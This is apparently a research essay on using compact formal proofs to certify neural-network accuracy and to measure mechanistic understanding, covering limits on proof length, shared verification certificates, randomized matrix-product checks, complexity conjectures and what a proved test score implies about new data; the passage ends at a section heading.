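Suppose the checking program C reads the labels of m out of N examples and returns b as a lower bound on accuracy. If we change every label C didn't read to a class the network doesn't output for that image, C still returns b, because everything it read is the same. But the network now gets at most m examples right, so b can't be more than m/N if C is valid for every possible set of labels. Proving 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore requires reading at least 8,500 labels.

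Even though the dataset is fixed, C has to be valid for labels other than the real ones. Otherwise, for a network with 89% accuracy, C could return 0.89 without reading anything and the bound would be true, but the accompanying argument, Q, would have to go through the labels itself to establish the 89%. Gross and colleagues can leave Q out of the proof's length only because their Q is short and covers all possible weights.

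The minimum is lower if the checker has information about the labels in advance. In Max-of-4, the label is the largest number in the sequence, so the checker can compute it from the input. On CIFAR-10, a checker that may assume exactly 1,000 images per class can prove without reading any labels that a network that always outputs "frog" is 10% accurate. This assumption is almost no help for a network that outputs all ten classes about equally often, because its predictions could still all be wrong on a large set of images whose labels are unread. A checker that picks labels at random can also stop much earlier if a small chance of error is acceptable.

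### Pixels and weights

The checker can skip a pixel if it can prove that no value of that pixel would change the network's output. Researchers already prove such facts to show that an attacker who alters a few pixels can't change an image's label. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) works with some proofs that let 100 or more pixels take any value, about a tenth of a CIFAR-10 image. But such a proof takes more computation than a forward pass, while reading 100 pixels takes 300 operations, so skipping them would make the accuracy proof longer.

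A checker can also skip some weights, such as those that only ever multiply zeros. A mixture-of-experts model sends each input through only some of its parts, so most of its weights go unused on any one input. Gross told Filan that a brute-force proof for DeepSeek-V3, which has 600 to 700 billion parameters, should therefore be about as long as one for a 40-billion-parameter model. But the inputs in a large dataset will probably use all the parts between them, so a checker would still read nearly every weight at least once.

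A proof about a trained network will usually have to use every parameter and data point at least once. Gross's target for a good explanation is a proof whose length is the number of parameters plus the number of data points, whereas brute force takes roughly their product. The numerical-integration proof for modular addition roughly meets this target for one layer. Once a proof is this short, Gross said, most of it is needed to show that this particular network matches the explanation. A better account of how any network could do the task would no longer shorten it much.

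### The limit for CIFAR-10

ResNet-18 is a standard image classifier with 18 layers. The version for 32-by-32 images has 11.2 million weights, and a forward pass takes about 1.1 billion FLOPs because the network applies the same small filters at up to 1,024 positions in the image. Brute force on the 10,000 test images takes about 1.1 × 10¹³ FLOPs. The test file has 30.7 million bytes, so reading every weight and byte once takes about 4.2 × 10⁷ operations. The compression ratio is therefore at most about 265,000, or 2¹⁸.

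For N examples, F FLOPs per forward pass, P weights and x numbers per example, the limit is

compression ratio ≤ N·F / (P + N·x).

More images would barely raise the ratio. For ResNet-18, it can't exceed F/x, which is about 360,000. A fully connected network uses each weight only once per image, so F is about 2P and the ratio can't exceed 2N, or 20,000 for this test set.

These limits are probably far out of reach. A proof at the limit of 4.2 × 10⁷ operations would establish the accuracy on 10,000 images with 4% of the computation of one forward pass. Gross told Filan he thinks the best possible proof that uses about one forward pass of computation just runs the network on one example. He would therefore judge a proof against the best possible proof of the same length, but nobody knows how good that proof is.

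A more realistic assumption is that each case takes about one forward pass to check. If assigning images to cases takes almost no computation, the compression ratio is then the average number of images per case.

| Proof for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | FLOPs | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| One case for every 10 images | 1.1 × 10¹² | 10 |
| One case per class | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 1,000 |
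| Reading every weight and byte once | 4.2 × 10⁷ | 265,000 |

### Why a list limits the saving

The ratios for Max-of-K are much larger. For sequences of twenty numbers, Gross and colleagues' figures imply a ratio of 2¹¹⁹, or about 2¹⁰⁹ if brute force takes a more plausible 350,000 FLOPs per sequence.

The cubic proof can be this short because checking it doesn't require reading the inputs. A one-line rule defines all 2¹²⁰ sequences, and making the sequences one number longer multiplies the work of brute force by 64 but hardly changes the rule. When the dataset is a list of examples, each new example adds one forward pass to brute force and its own length to what the checker must read. Both grow in proportion to the list, so the ratio between them levels off.

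The same would happen to Max-of-20 if someone replaced the rule with a list of sequences. A proof would have to read twenty numbers per sequence, and running the model on each sequence takes about 350,000 FLOPs. The ratio of brute-force compute to proof compute could therefore never exceed about 17,000 (2¹⁴), however long the list was.

The limit is higher for text than for images, because a token is a single number and a forward pass on it uses most of the network's weights. For the TinyStories model, reading the 480 million tokens and all the weights once would take about 5.5 × 10⁸ operations, compared with 6.4 × 10¹⁶ for brute force, so a proof could use at most about 2²⁷ times fewer operations. The planned crosscoder proof would use only nearly 60 times fewer, even if its error terms were small enough. In both domains, the need to read the data and weights leaves plenty of room for shorter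 proofs.

### Images close enough to share a case

Exact copies are the easiest images to merge. If two test images are identical and have the same label, one forward pass covers both. Near-copies, such as the same photograph saved at two quality settings, also need a proof that the small difference doesn't change the output. The number of copies in the test set limits the saving. If one test image in twenty were a near-copy of another, the compression ratio would be about 1.05.

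A prover could merge less similar images by using a certified region, a set of pixel arrays for which a verifier has proved that the network always outputs the same class. The region usually contains every array whose values are all within some radius of a central image's values. Once the verifier has certified a region as "ship", the checker can count any dataset image labelled "ship" as correct after confirming that it lies inside the region. This takes about 6,000 comparisons, far less work than a forward pass.

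These regions are tiny compared with the differences between photographs. Researchers who verify CIFAR-10 networks commonly use radii of 2/255 or 8/255, so each colour value can change by at most 2 or 8 steps out of 255. Two images fit in the same region only if they differ by at most 4 or 16 steps in each of their 3,072 values. Even a photograph and a copy shifted sideways by one pixel usually differ by more than this in some values. If a dark hull has a value of 50 and the sky behind it has a value of 200, the shift changes some values along the edge by 150.

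Better verifiers wouldn't solve this for an ordinary network, because a larger region usually contains adversarial examples, which are altered images that the network gets wrong. The claim about the whole region would therefore be false. An accuracy theorem about a list concerns only the images on that list, but an argument that uses the region has to cover the altered images too.

### Sharing only the later layers

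Images with very different pixels may have much more similar activations inside the network. In *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021) observed that the activations for two similar-looking handwritten digits move closer together from layer to layer. They used this to cover several inputs with one proof.

Their method stores "templates", each of which gives a range of values for every neuron in some middle layer. A verifier proves once that any activations within those ranges lead to a particular label. For a new input, the program runs the network as far as that layer and checks whether the activations fall within the ranges of a template. If they do, the program can assign that template's label and skip the remaining layers. Otherwise it runs them as usual, so the result is valid either way.

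Fischer and colleagues mostly shared work among altered versions of one image. Proving that no 2-by-2 patch can change the label of a handwritten digit takes 729 separate proofs, one for each patch position. Sharing work through templates made verification 1.2 to 2 times as fast for patches, and 1.6 to 2.9 times as fast for small rotations combined with changes in contrast and brightness.

In an appendix, they shared work among different images, as an accuracy proof needs to. They used a five-layer network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. They clustered training images by their activations, enclosed each cluster in a template, and kept up to 25 templates per digit at each of the third and fourth layers. They then verified a region around each test image with a radius of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

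The templates covered 60.6% of these regions, but total verification time fell only from 292 to 241 seconds, a factor of 1.21, because most of the matches came in late layers. For about 30% of the regions, the match came at the third layer and verification skipped two of the five layers. For another 30%, it came at the fourth and verification skipped one. If every layer takes equally long, this saves about 18% of the time, close to the measured 17%. More elaborate templates covered up to 65.2% of the regions, but took longer to check and gave a slightly smaller speed-up.

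A compact proof could do better in some respects. The prover could build the templates from the test images themselves and record which template each image fits, so the checker wouldn't have to search. A single image also fits into a template more easily than a region around it does. But Fischer and colleagues prepared their templates in advance with an exact solver and didn't count that time in the 241 seconds. A compact proof would have to include checking that up to 500 templates are valid. Skipping later layers also saves less in a plain forward pass of this network, since about two-thirds of its weights are in the first layer.

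The same trade-off would limit a proof for ResNet-18. Its four stages need similar amounts of computation, and the first takes about 27% of the FLOPs. Even if every image matched a template after the first stage, the compression ratio would be at most 3.6. If they matched only after the third, it would be 1.3. Late matches are more likely, because early convolutional layers combine only neighbouring pixels. Fischer and colleagues expect sharing to be hard in such networks until later layers combine information from across the image.

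A more recent method, in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), verifies small groups of different inputs together. It groups inputs that the network processes similarly, starting with larger groups of the most similar ones and using smaller groups for the rest. It merges each group's inputs at a middle layer, so it still has to process each input separately up to that layer.

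### Networks trained in the ordinary way

How much sharing is possible depends heavily on the network's training. Das and colleagues tested templates on 750,000 verification tasks per network, all variants of just ten images. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the standard templates covered 0% of the tasks, and looking for matches made verification about 10% slower. For one network trained to withstand altered patches, the best choice of templates covered 68% to 79% of the tasks and made verification 1.45 to 1.8 times as fast. For a convolutional network trained in the same way, templates covered 85% to 89% of the tasks but made verification only 1.03 to 1.08 times as fast.

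Das and colleagues explain the failures in terms of unstable neurons. A ReLU neuron is stable over a set of inputs if it is on for all of them or off for all of them, and unstable otherwise. The verifier has to allow for both states of an unstable neuron, which adds error that grows from layer to layer. A template has to allow for every neuron that is unstable in any of the tasks it covers. If different tasks make different neurons unstable, a template that covers many tasks becomes too loose to prove anything.

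However, stability isn't enough. In the early layers of the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, most neurons were stable across the tasks, but the templates matched very few of them.

The problem would probably be worse across different photographs. Das and colleagues note that a neuron could be reliably on in some tasks and reliably off in others, which would make it unstable in a shared template. They found none in their experiments, where the tasks varied a single image. Such neurons should be common across photographs of different ships, since a network could hardly tell images apart if the same neurons were on for all of them.

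For example, suppose one image gives two neurons the values 2 and 0, another gives them 0 and 2, and the network answers "ship" if their sum is above 1. The sum is 2 for both images, so the network correctly answers "ship" for each. But a template of this kind that covers both images must let each neuron range from 0 to 2, which includes the case where both are 0 and the network doesn't answer "ship". The template therefore can't verify the two images together, although each is easy to verify separately.

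The crosscoder construction tries to avoid this problem by letting images share single features without being alike as a whole.

### Data that can be summarised in advance

For some scores, a checker can replace the whole dataset with a short summary. Take a linear model that predicts a number y from an image x by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results, which gives w·x. Its average squared error over the dataset is

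average of (w·x − y)² = wᵀAw − 2wᵀb + c,

where A holds the average product of every pair of pixel values, b holds the average product of y with each pixel value, and c is the average of y². These averages are called second moments. They don't depend on the weights, so once someone has calculated them, the squared error of any linear model follows without going back to the images.

Summarizing the images by their second-moment matrix A saves work only when A is reused across many models. Running a linear classifier with ten outputs on CIFAR-10's test images takes 614 million FLOPs. Calculating its squared error from A takes only about 190 million, but calculating A takes about 94 billion, or 150 times as much as running the classifier. Using A therefore reduces the total computation only after about 220 classifiers. Giving A to the checker as a hint doesn't help much, because a deterministic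 checker still has to confirm that A matches the images.

Accuracy has no such summary, even for a linear model. Consider two datasets of three one-pixel examples, all labelled "positive". The pixel values are −1, 5 and 5 in the first dataset, and 1, 1 and 7 in the second. Both have an average of 3 and an average square of 17, so any given linear model has the same squared error on both. But a classifier that outputs "positive" when the pixel is above zero is 67% accurate on the first and 100% accurate on the second.

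The second moments can still provide a lower bound. If the labels are +1 and −1, a prediction with the wrong sign has a squared error of at least 1, so accuracy is at least 1 minus the average squared error. In the example, a weight of 3/17 gives the smallest average squared error, 8/17, which proves an accuracy of at least 9/17, or about 53%, on both datasets. This is consistent with the minimum number of labels a proof must read, because calculating the moments required reading every label.

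Deep networks lose even this advantage. The last layer is usually linear, so the squared error depends on the second moments of the activations that enter it. But those activations change with the earlier weights, and calculating them means running the network on every image. If every nonlinear step were a square, one could use moments of the pixels instead. With two hidden layers, the squared error would then depend on products of up to eight pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has about 10²³ such products, while the whole test set has only 30.7 million pixel values.

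### Large models without retraining

This evidence fits Gross's expectation that a proof for an unmodified large language model would amount to running it, with a few extremely similar cases merged. He told Filan that merging data points that differ only in a word's capitalisation probably wouldn't make the bound vacuous, but guessed that most existing explanations more complicated than this would.

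A proof can merge some of the computation for different texts without approximation. Most language models process each token using only that token and the ones before it, so two stories with the same opening words have identical activations until they diverge, and the checker can compute those activations once. But if a typical story has 200 tokens and shares its first ten with an earlier one, this saves only 5% of the work.

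## Whether a short proof must contain understanding

If the checker may use random numbers, someone who understands nothing about a network can establish its exact accuracy on a fixed test set using a small fraction of the computation that brute force requires. Gross's claim that nobody can find a reasonably short proof without understanding therefore depends on whether there is a good reason to exclude randomness.

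### Checking a product without computing it

Most of the computation in a forward pass is matrix multiplication. For one layer, let X be the inputs, with one row per example, W the weights, and Y the claimed product XW. Freivalds' 1977 check tests whether Y is right without multiplying X by W. The checker draws a random vector r with one entry per output and compares Yr with X(Wr). Wr is a single column, so multiplying X by it takes little work.

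A correct Y always passes. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (Chen, 2026) gives an example of a wrong Y, where the errors in one row are 1 and −1. The check misses these errors if r is (1, 1), because they cancel, but finds them if r is (1, 0). In general, if an entry of r multiplies a nonzero error, changing that entry from 0 to 1 changes the row's total, so the total can't be zero for both values. With random zeros and ones, a wrong Y therefore passes at most half the time, and the chance that it passes 40 repetitions is below one in a trillion. *Maverick* (2026), which is about verifying the output of language models, describes a version in a finite field, such as whole numbers modulo a prime, where the chance of error in a single test is at most one divided by the size of the field.

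For N examples, d inputs and m outputs, the costs in FLOPs are

multiplying: 2Ndm; checking: 2(dm + Nd + Nm).

For a whole network, the prover supplies every layer's results for every example. The checker tests each multiplication, applies the ReLUs itself, and compares the final scores with the labels. The table gives the FLOPs for a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images.

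| Step | Running the network | Checking supplied results |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 pixels to 1,000 neurons | 6.1 × 10¹⁰ | 8.8 × 10⁷ |
| 1,000 neurons to 1,000 neurons | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ | 4.2 × 10⁷ |
| 1,000 neurons to 10 scores | 2.0 × 10⁸ | 2.0 × 10⁷ |
| ReLUs | 2.0 × 10⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁷ |
| Total | 8.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.7 × 10⁸ |

The check takes as much computation as 21 forward passes and gives the exact accuracy on all 10,000 images. Using that computation to run the network on 21 images would prove an accuracy of only 0.21%. The compression ratio is about 480 and the tightness is 1. The check takes about five times as many operations as reading every weight and pixel once, and it would work just as well on a network with random weights.

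The saving is smaller for convolutional networks, because each output depends on fewer weights. In a layer with 3-by-3 filters and 64 channels in and out, checking takes about 58 times less computation than running. With 512 channels, it takes about 460 times less, and for all of ResNet-18, roughly 100 times less. A compact proof that checks each case with one forward pass would have to cover about 100 photographs per case to save as much computation.

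Freivalds' check saves no work on a single image, because computing Wr takes as much work as the layer. In floating point, rounding can also make Yr and X(Wr) differ slightly even when Y is right, so either the network has to use integers or the checker has to allow a tolerance that could hide small errors.

### One made-up input in place of thousands

*Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur* (Williams, 2016) gives a way to check a computation on many inputs without seeing the intermediate results. The method applies to any calculation built from additions and multiplications in a finite field.

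Suppose the calculation is squaring and the inputs are 3 and 5. The line 3 + 2x equals 3 at x = 0 and 5 at x = 1. Squaring it gives 9 + 12x + 4x², which equals 9 at x = 0 and 25 at x = 1, so this one polynomial contains both answers. The prover sends the polynomial's coefficients. The checker picks a random x, say 10, where the line equals 23, and confirms that 23² = 529 = 9 + 120 + 400. A prover who wanted to pass off 26 as the square of 5 might send 9 + 13x + 4x², but at x = 10 this gives 539 instead of 529.

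With K inputs of n numbers each, the checker fits one polynomial to each of the n positions, evaluates these polynomials at a random x, and runs the calculation once on the resulting input, which usually isn't in the dataset. If the calculation has degree D, two different candidate polynomials can agree on at most K·D values of x, so a large enough field makes the chance of error tiny. Ignoring logarithmic factors, checking takes about K × max(n, D) + s operations, where s is the size of the calculation, compared with K × s for running it on every input.

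This method doesn't suit ordinary networks well because a ReLU isn't a polynomial. A polynomial that matches a ReLU on all 65,536 values of a 16-bit number can have a degree of up to 65,535, and degrees multiply from layer to layer. For a network with ReLUs, supplying the activations and using Freivalds' check is easier.

Williams also showed how to check a sum over every setting of v true-or-false inputs in about 2^(v/2) steps instead of 2^v. Randomised checks can therefore also save computation on datasets defined by a rule. But for Max-of-20, v is 120, so the check would take about 2⁶⁰ steps, far more than the 2²⁹ FLOPs of the cubic proof.

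### Proofs that hide the weights

With a cryptographic proof of accuracy, the person checking doesn't even need to see the network. The owner publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them, and then proves that a network matching this commitment has the stated accuracy on a public dataset. *zkCNN* (2021) does this for convolutional networks. Such a proof can be "zero-knowledge", meaning it reveals nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the claim, so a reader can't learn from it how the network works.

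This would be useful to a buyer who wants assurance about a secret model, since they can't run the model or draw a sample themselves. Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the network, but that computation doesn't count toward the proof's length.

In an interactive check, the prover must commit to an answer before learning the checker's random choice. Cryptographic systems often avoid this exchange by computing the "random" choice from the proof itself with a hash function, which scrambles data unpredictably. A dishonest prover would have to search for a false proof whose hash gives a favourable choice. The guarantee therefore assumes that nobody has enough computing power, or a clever enough method, to find one. Under such assumptions, checking a proof can take less time than reading the model's weights.

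### Is there a good reason to exclude randomness?

Gross and colleagues can reply to these examples that their theorem requires a bound valid for every set of weights, with no chance of error and no assumption about the prover. A record of Freivalds' check with a particular r doesn't meet this standard, because anyone who knows r in advance can hide errors from it. For example, if r is (1, 1), adding 1 to one output and subtracting 1 from another cancel out in the check.

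This matters when a proof has to convince strangers, but much less when someone uses proofs to grade an AI system's explanation of a network, because the grader can draw r themselves after receiving the explanation. An error chance of one in a trillion hardly matters then. Gross started with deterministic proofs partly for convenience, and he is open to schemes that prove part of a result and sample the rest. But a grader who allows random tests of the unproved part must also allow Freivalds' check or explain why only one kind of random test is acceptable.

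There is a better argument for requiring proofs to be deterministic. If nobody can check a matrix product deterministically with much less work than computing it, a short deterministic proof has to exploit something particular about the weights or the data, such as the nearly rank-one attention table in Max-of-4. Requiring determinism would then be principled, because it would exclude the known shortcuts that work on every network.

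### Removing the randomness from Freivalds' check

The obvious deterministic version uses a fixed list of vectors instead of random ones. If a layer has 1,000 outputs, then for any list of 999 vectors, some nonzero row of errors is perpendicular to all of them and passes every test. A safe list therefore needs 1,000 vectors, and testing them all takes more work than multiplying the matrices.

When all the errors are whole numbers smaller than 1,000, a single vector of powers of 1,000 (1, 1,000, 1,000,000 and so on) is enough. An error in a later position outweighs all the earlier ones combined, so the errors can't cancel. But with 1,000 outputs the last entry has almost 3,000 digits, and arithmetic on such long numbers eliminates the entire saving.

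Other researchers have reduced the randomness without eliminating it. Künnemann (2018), in *On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm*, reports that about log₂ n random bits are enough for the check on n-by-n matrices. Removing the randomness by trying every combination of those bits means running the check about n times, which takes about n³ operations, as many as schoolbook multiplication. Gasieniec (2016), in *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products*, gives fast deterministic methods for products known to contain only a few wrong entries, which a checker who doesn't trust the prover can't assume. *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (2023) still described finding a deterministic check faster than multiplication as a key goal.

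Chen proved in November 2026 that no such check exists in a model with exact real numbers. Any deterministic method that correctly decides whether AB = C for all n-by-n real matrices needs at least on the order of n^ω steps, where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication. Multiplying takes about n^ω steps, so checking and multiplying have the same exponent. An OpenAI model had just settled the value of ω, which OpenAI's paper of 24 November shows is exactly 9/4, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026). Freivalds' check takes about n² steps, so for n = 10,000 a deterministic check would take about ten times as many, ignoring constant factors.

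This is the best support so far for the idea that a short deterministic proof needs to use a network's structure, but it doesn't prove Gross's claim. Real networks have finite precision, and Chen leaves open the corresponding question for some finite number systems. An accuracy bound also needs only enough precision to show that the right class has the highest score, rather than exact products.

The most important gap is that Chen's checker receives only the two matrices and the claimed product, whereas a compact proof may include any other string that helps. Künnemann asked whether a certificate of this kind could let a deterministic checker finish in about n² steps. If it could, a prover could replace Freivalds' check with a deterministic version that is nearly as short and contains no more understanding.

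### Comparing every pair of vectors

Gross sees a related obstacle in structureless noise, where a proof may need to show that every pair of vectors is nearly orthogonal, with a dot product close to zero. He told Filan that doing this much faster than computing every dot product would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science.

The closest well-studied problem is orthogonal vectors, the problem of deciding whether a list of n vectors of zeros and ones contains a pair whose dot product is zero. According to the orthogonal vectors conjecture, no algorithm solves this in n^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε > 0, even when the vectors' length is only a constant times log n.

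Until October 2026, the main evidence for the conjecture came from satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values for v variables that satisfy every clause of a logical formula. The reduction splits the variables into two halves, each with 2^(v/2) possible settings. Each setting becomes a vector with one entry per clause, equal to 0 if the setting satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't. Two vectors, one from each half, are orthogonal exactly when their settings together satisfy every clause. A fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would therefore solve satisfiability in 2^((1−ε/2)v) steps, which is impossible under the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH).

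SETH is now known to be false. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time of the new algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic as 2^O(v log log v/√log v) for clauses of any fixed length. This also refutes the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique* (Chukhin, 2026) lists the other hypotheses refuted that month and those that remain.

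| Conjecture | What it says | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | Finding three of n whole numbers that sum to zero takes about n² steps | False; n^1.9992 is enough |
| ETH | Satisfiability with three variables per clause takes exponential time | False |
| SETH | With longer clauses, the time approaches 2^v | False |
| Nondeterministic SETH | Even checking a supplied proof that a formula has no solution takes almost 2^v steps | False |
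| Orthogonal vectors | Finding an orthogonal pair takes about n² steps | Open |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) | For a formula of length L, no algorithm takes only 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps | Open |

The reduction goes only from satisfiability to orthogonal vectors, so refuting SETH doesn't produce a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors. Chukhin notes that the best known algorithm is still only slightly faster than trying every pair. Chukhin also proved the conjecture for circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates, when the vectors' length is a suitable power of log n. But general algorithms aren't limited to such circuits, and *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) has since refuted another conjecture about exhaustive search. SH doesn't rule out a somewhat faster algorithm for orthogonal vectors, because the resulting satisfiability algorithm would be slower than those SH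 rules out, which are much faster than the new ones.

Unconditional limits are far weaker. Infobae reports that OpenAI's matrix-multiplication paper also proved that checking whether all items on a list are different needs Boolean circuits that grow faster than the list. Researchers had sought such a bound since the early 1970s, but it is still far below n².

Of the refuted hypotheses, nondeterministic SETH matters most for compact proofs, because it concerned checkers that receive hints. If a hint let a checker confirm in n^(2−ε) steps that a list contains no orthogonal pair, the same reduction would give short proofs that formulas have no solution. Under nondeterministic SETH, such proofs don't exist. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the new algorithm is deterministic, so it needs no hint. Nondeterministic SETH also implied that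 nobody could efficiently remove the randomness from Williams's polynomial test, even with hints. It is now an open question again whether that randomness can be removed and whether hints allow the faster check for orthogonal pairs.

Gross's obstacle also differs from orthogonal vectors because a proof about noise needs an upper limit on the largest dot product, not a pair whose dot product is exactly zero. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026) cites a reduction from a whole-number version of orthogonal vectors to finding the largest dot product exactly, and notes that hardness results that start from orthogonal vectors survive the refutation of SETH. These results concern exact answers for the hardest possible lists of vectors. A network's vectors may be easier, and a rough limit may be enough.

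The average overlap is already easy to prove. If the rows of a matrix V are n vectors of length 1 and dimension d, their n² dot products are the entries of VVᵀ. The squares of these entries have the same sum as the squares of the entries of VᵀV, which is only d by d. For the TinyStories model's 50,257 tokens and width of 768, computing VᵀV takes about 65 times less work than comparing every pair. But the squared dot products between different tokens' vectors always sum to at least 3.2 million, and two identical vectors add only 2 to this total, so the total can't rule out a few badly overlapping pairs.

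Randomness also makes the worst pair easy to check, at least for vectors whose entries are all +1 or −1. The dot product of two such vectors is d minus twice the number of positions where they differ. Williams gave a randomised proof that certifies, for every vector on a list, how many others differ from it in at most k positions. It takes about n·d steps, and two such proofs can bound every dot product from above and below.

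Gross proposes to fix this by choosing the vectors systematically. *Optimal universal sets for submodular functions* (2026) describes a deterministic procedure that goes through all vectors of plus and minus signs in order and keeps each one that is nearly orthogonal to those already chosen. For a width of 768 there are 2⁷⁶⁸ candidates, which is too many to check. A proof would need vectors whose overlaps are easy to calculate from a formula, and someone would have to retrain or adjust the network to use them.

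### What a short proof is evidence of

Even if randomness is excluded, some shortcuts require no understanding of the model. Strassen's method multiplies two matrices, each cut into four blocks, with seven block products instead of eight. Applying it at three levels of recursion leaves 67% of the multiplications but adds some additions. The method is deterministic and works for any weights, so it can shorten a brute-force proof. In theory, the saving could be much larger. For n × n matrices with n = 10,000, going from n³ to n^(9/4) operations would be a 1,000-fold reduction, ignoring constant factors. A compression ratio measured against ordinary multiplication therefore reflects faster arithmetic as well as understanding.

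Merging duplicate images also shortens a proof, but it teaches the author something only about the dataset, not about the network.

Even a proof based on understanding contains a lot of routine work to show that the particular weights match the explanation. This work is mostly fiddly matrix bounds, and Gross told Filan that the same bounds had worked for Max-of-K, modular addition and group operations. A tighter general bound would improve the proofs in all three studies without anyone learning more about the networks.

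A better test of understanding is how a proof's bound changes from one network to another. Freivalds' check and fast multiplication give the exact accuracy of any network of the right shape, including an untrained one. By contrast, when the group-operation proofs of Wu and colleagues failed, the network's weights often didn't match the explanation. If a deterministic proof is much shorter than the best general method and gives a good bound only when the weights match its explanation, it is strong evidence that its author understood how the network works.

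## What a proved test score says about new data

Suppose someone proves that a network labels at least 9,500 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images correctly. People who use the network mostly care about its accuracy on other photographs from the wider population that the test images came from. To infer that accuracy from the test score, we have to assume that the test images are a random sample from the population and that the network doesn't depend on which images were sampled. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht et al., 2018) describes this as arguably the core assumption of machine learning. A theorem about the network's weights can't establish this assumption, which concerns how people collected the images and built the network.

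### From the list to the population

Let p be the accuracy on the population and s̄ the accuracy on the list. Each image counts as 1 if the network gets it right and 0 if it doesn't. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of N independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its expected value:

P(|s̄ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2Nt²).

If we accept a 5% chance of error, we can set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for t:

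t = √[ ln(2/0.05) / (2N) ] = √(3.689 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136.

In at least 95% of samples of 10,000 images, s̄ and p therefore differ by less than about 1.4 percentage points. The margin is proportional to 1/√N, so halving it requires 40,000 images.

A compact proof gives only a lower bound, so only one direction matters. The factor of 2 drops out and the margin falls to 1.2 points. If the proof establishes s̄ ≥ b, then with 95% confidence

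p ≥ s̄ − 0.012 ≥ b − 0.012.

The first inequality can fail if the sample was unlucky, but the second is certain, so the prover can choose b after studying the list without weakening the result.

A proved score gives the same lower bound on population accuracy as an equal measured score. For a score of 95%, that bound is 93.8%. But a proof that the score is at least 70% gives a bound of only 68.8%, even if the network's actual score is 95%. Getting 38 out of 40 randomly chosen test images right would give a higher bound, 75.6%.

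Hoeffding's inequality is conservative for accurate networks because their results vary less from sample to sample. An exact binomial calculation raises the 93.8% figure to about 94.6%, and the 68.8% figure only to about 69.2%. Almost all of the gap comes from the looseness of the proof.

### No errors in 10,000

Suppose the network gets every image on the list right. If its error rate on the population is q, the chance of no errors in N independent images is (1 − q)^N. For q = 0.03% and N = 10,000, this chance is about 5%. A perfect score therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 0.03%, or 3/N. At that rate, the network would make about 300 errors in a million images. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would require about three million images without an error.

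A compact proof has to be almost perfectly tight to support even the 0.03% limit. If it leaves ten of the 10,000 images unproved, the limit rises to about 0.17%.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) show in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* that a perfect score can leave errors undetected. They trained small transformers to decide whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers is correct, using numbers of 8, 10 and 12 bits. They accepted a model only if it made no errors on two fixed checks, one from the training data and one from the validation data, each with up to 20,000 pairs of numbers. For every pair, the check included the correct sum and each version of it with one bit flipped. They then tested 150 accepted models at each bit length on a held-out quarter of all pairs.

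| Length of numbers | Held-out examples | Models with errors, out of 150 | Median errors in those models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 163,840 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 bits | 3,145,728 | 10 | 5 |
| 12 bits | 58,720,256 | 44 | 15.5 |

These failures are consistent with the calculation above. A model can answer all 20,000 checked pairs correctly and still fail on 0.015% of all pairs. The worst 12-bit model made 292 errors, which is at most 0.007% of the held-out pairs.

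Checking more examples would have been a slow way to find the errors, because different models mostly failed on different inputs. At 10 bits, no two of the ten faulty models shared an error. Ten well-chosen examples would expose all ten models, but a random sample would need about 3.01 million of the 3.15 million held-out examples to have a 95% chance of doing so.

### Why examples alone can't certify every input

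Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also prove that ruling out such errors from examples can be extremely hard. They call a set of labelled examples a certificate if every function in a chosen class that matches the target on those examples also matches it on every input.

Their sharpest theorem is about threshold circuits, in which each gate outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches some threshold. It covers any function of n bits that such a circuit computes with s gates and a fixed depth of at least two, where s grows at most polynomially in n. If the class also includes circuits of the same depth with s + 1 gates, a certificate for the function needs all 2ⁿ possible inputs.

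The proof uses the extra gate to detect one input and change the circuit's answer on it. There is one such altered circuit for every input, and each example rules out only one of them. Without the extra gate, some functions have polynomial-size certificates.

For transformers, the equivalent change adds one attention head to the last layer and six numbers to each position's residual stream. This theorem gives the same minimum of 2ⁿ examples. It assumes limited numerical precision, above a fixed threshold, and a simplified attention that averages only the highest-scoring positions.

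Certificates still need exponentially many examples even if the number of errors allowed grows polynomially with n. A polynomial number of well-chosen examples is enough if a fixed share of inputs may be wrong, but that share can be a lot of inputs. For example, 0.03% of the 16.8 million pairs of 12-bit numbers is about 5,000 pairs.

These theorems cover the worst case within a class and don't show that ordinary training produces networks with hidden overrides. They also apply only to someone who sees just the network's inputs and outputs. A proof that uses the weights could reveal the additional gate, and the cubic proof for Max-of-4 covers millions of sequences without running the model on them. But a brute-force proof uses the weights only to compute outputs on the listed inputs, so it gives no more information about other inputs than a set of labelled examples.

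### A second test set for CIFAR-10

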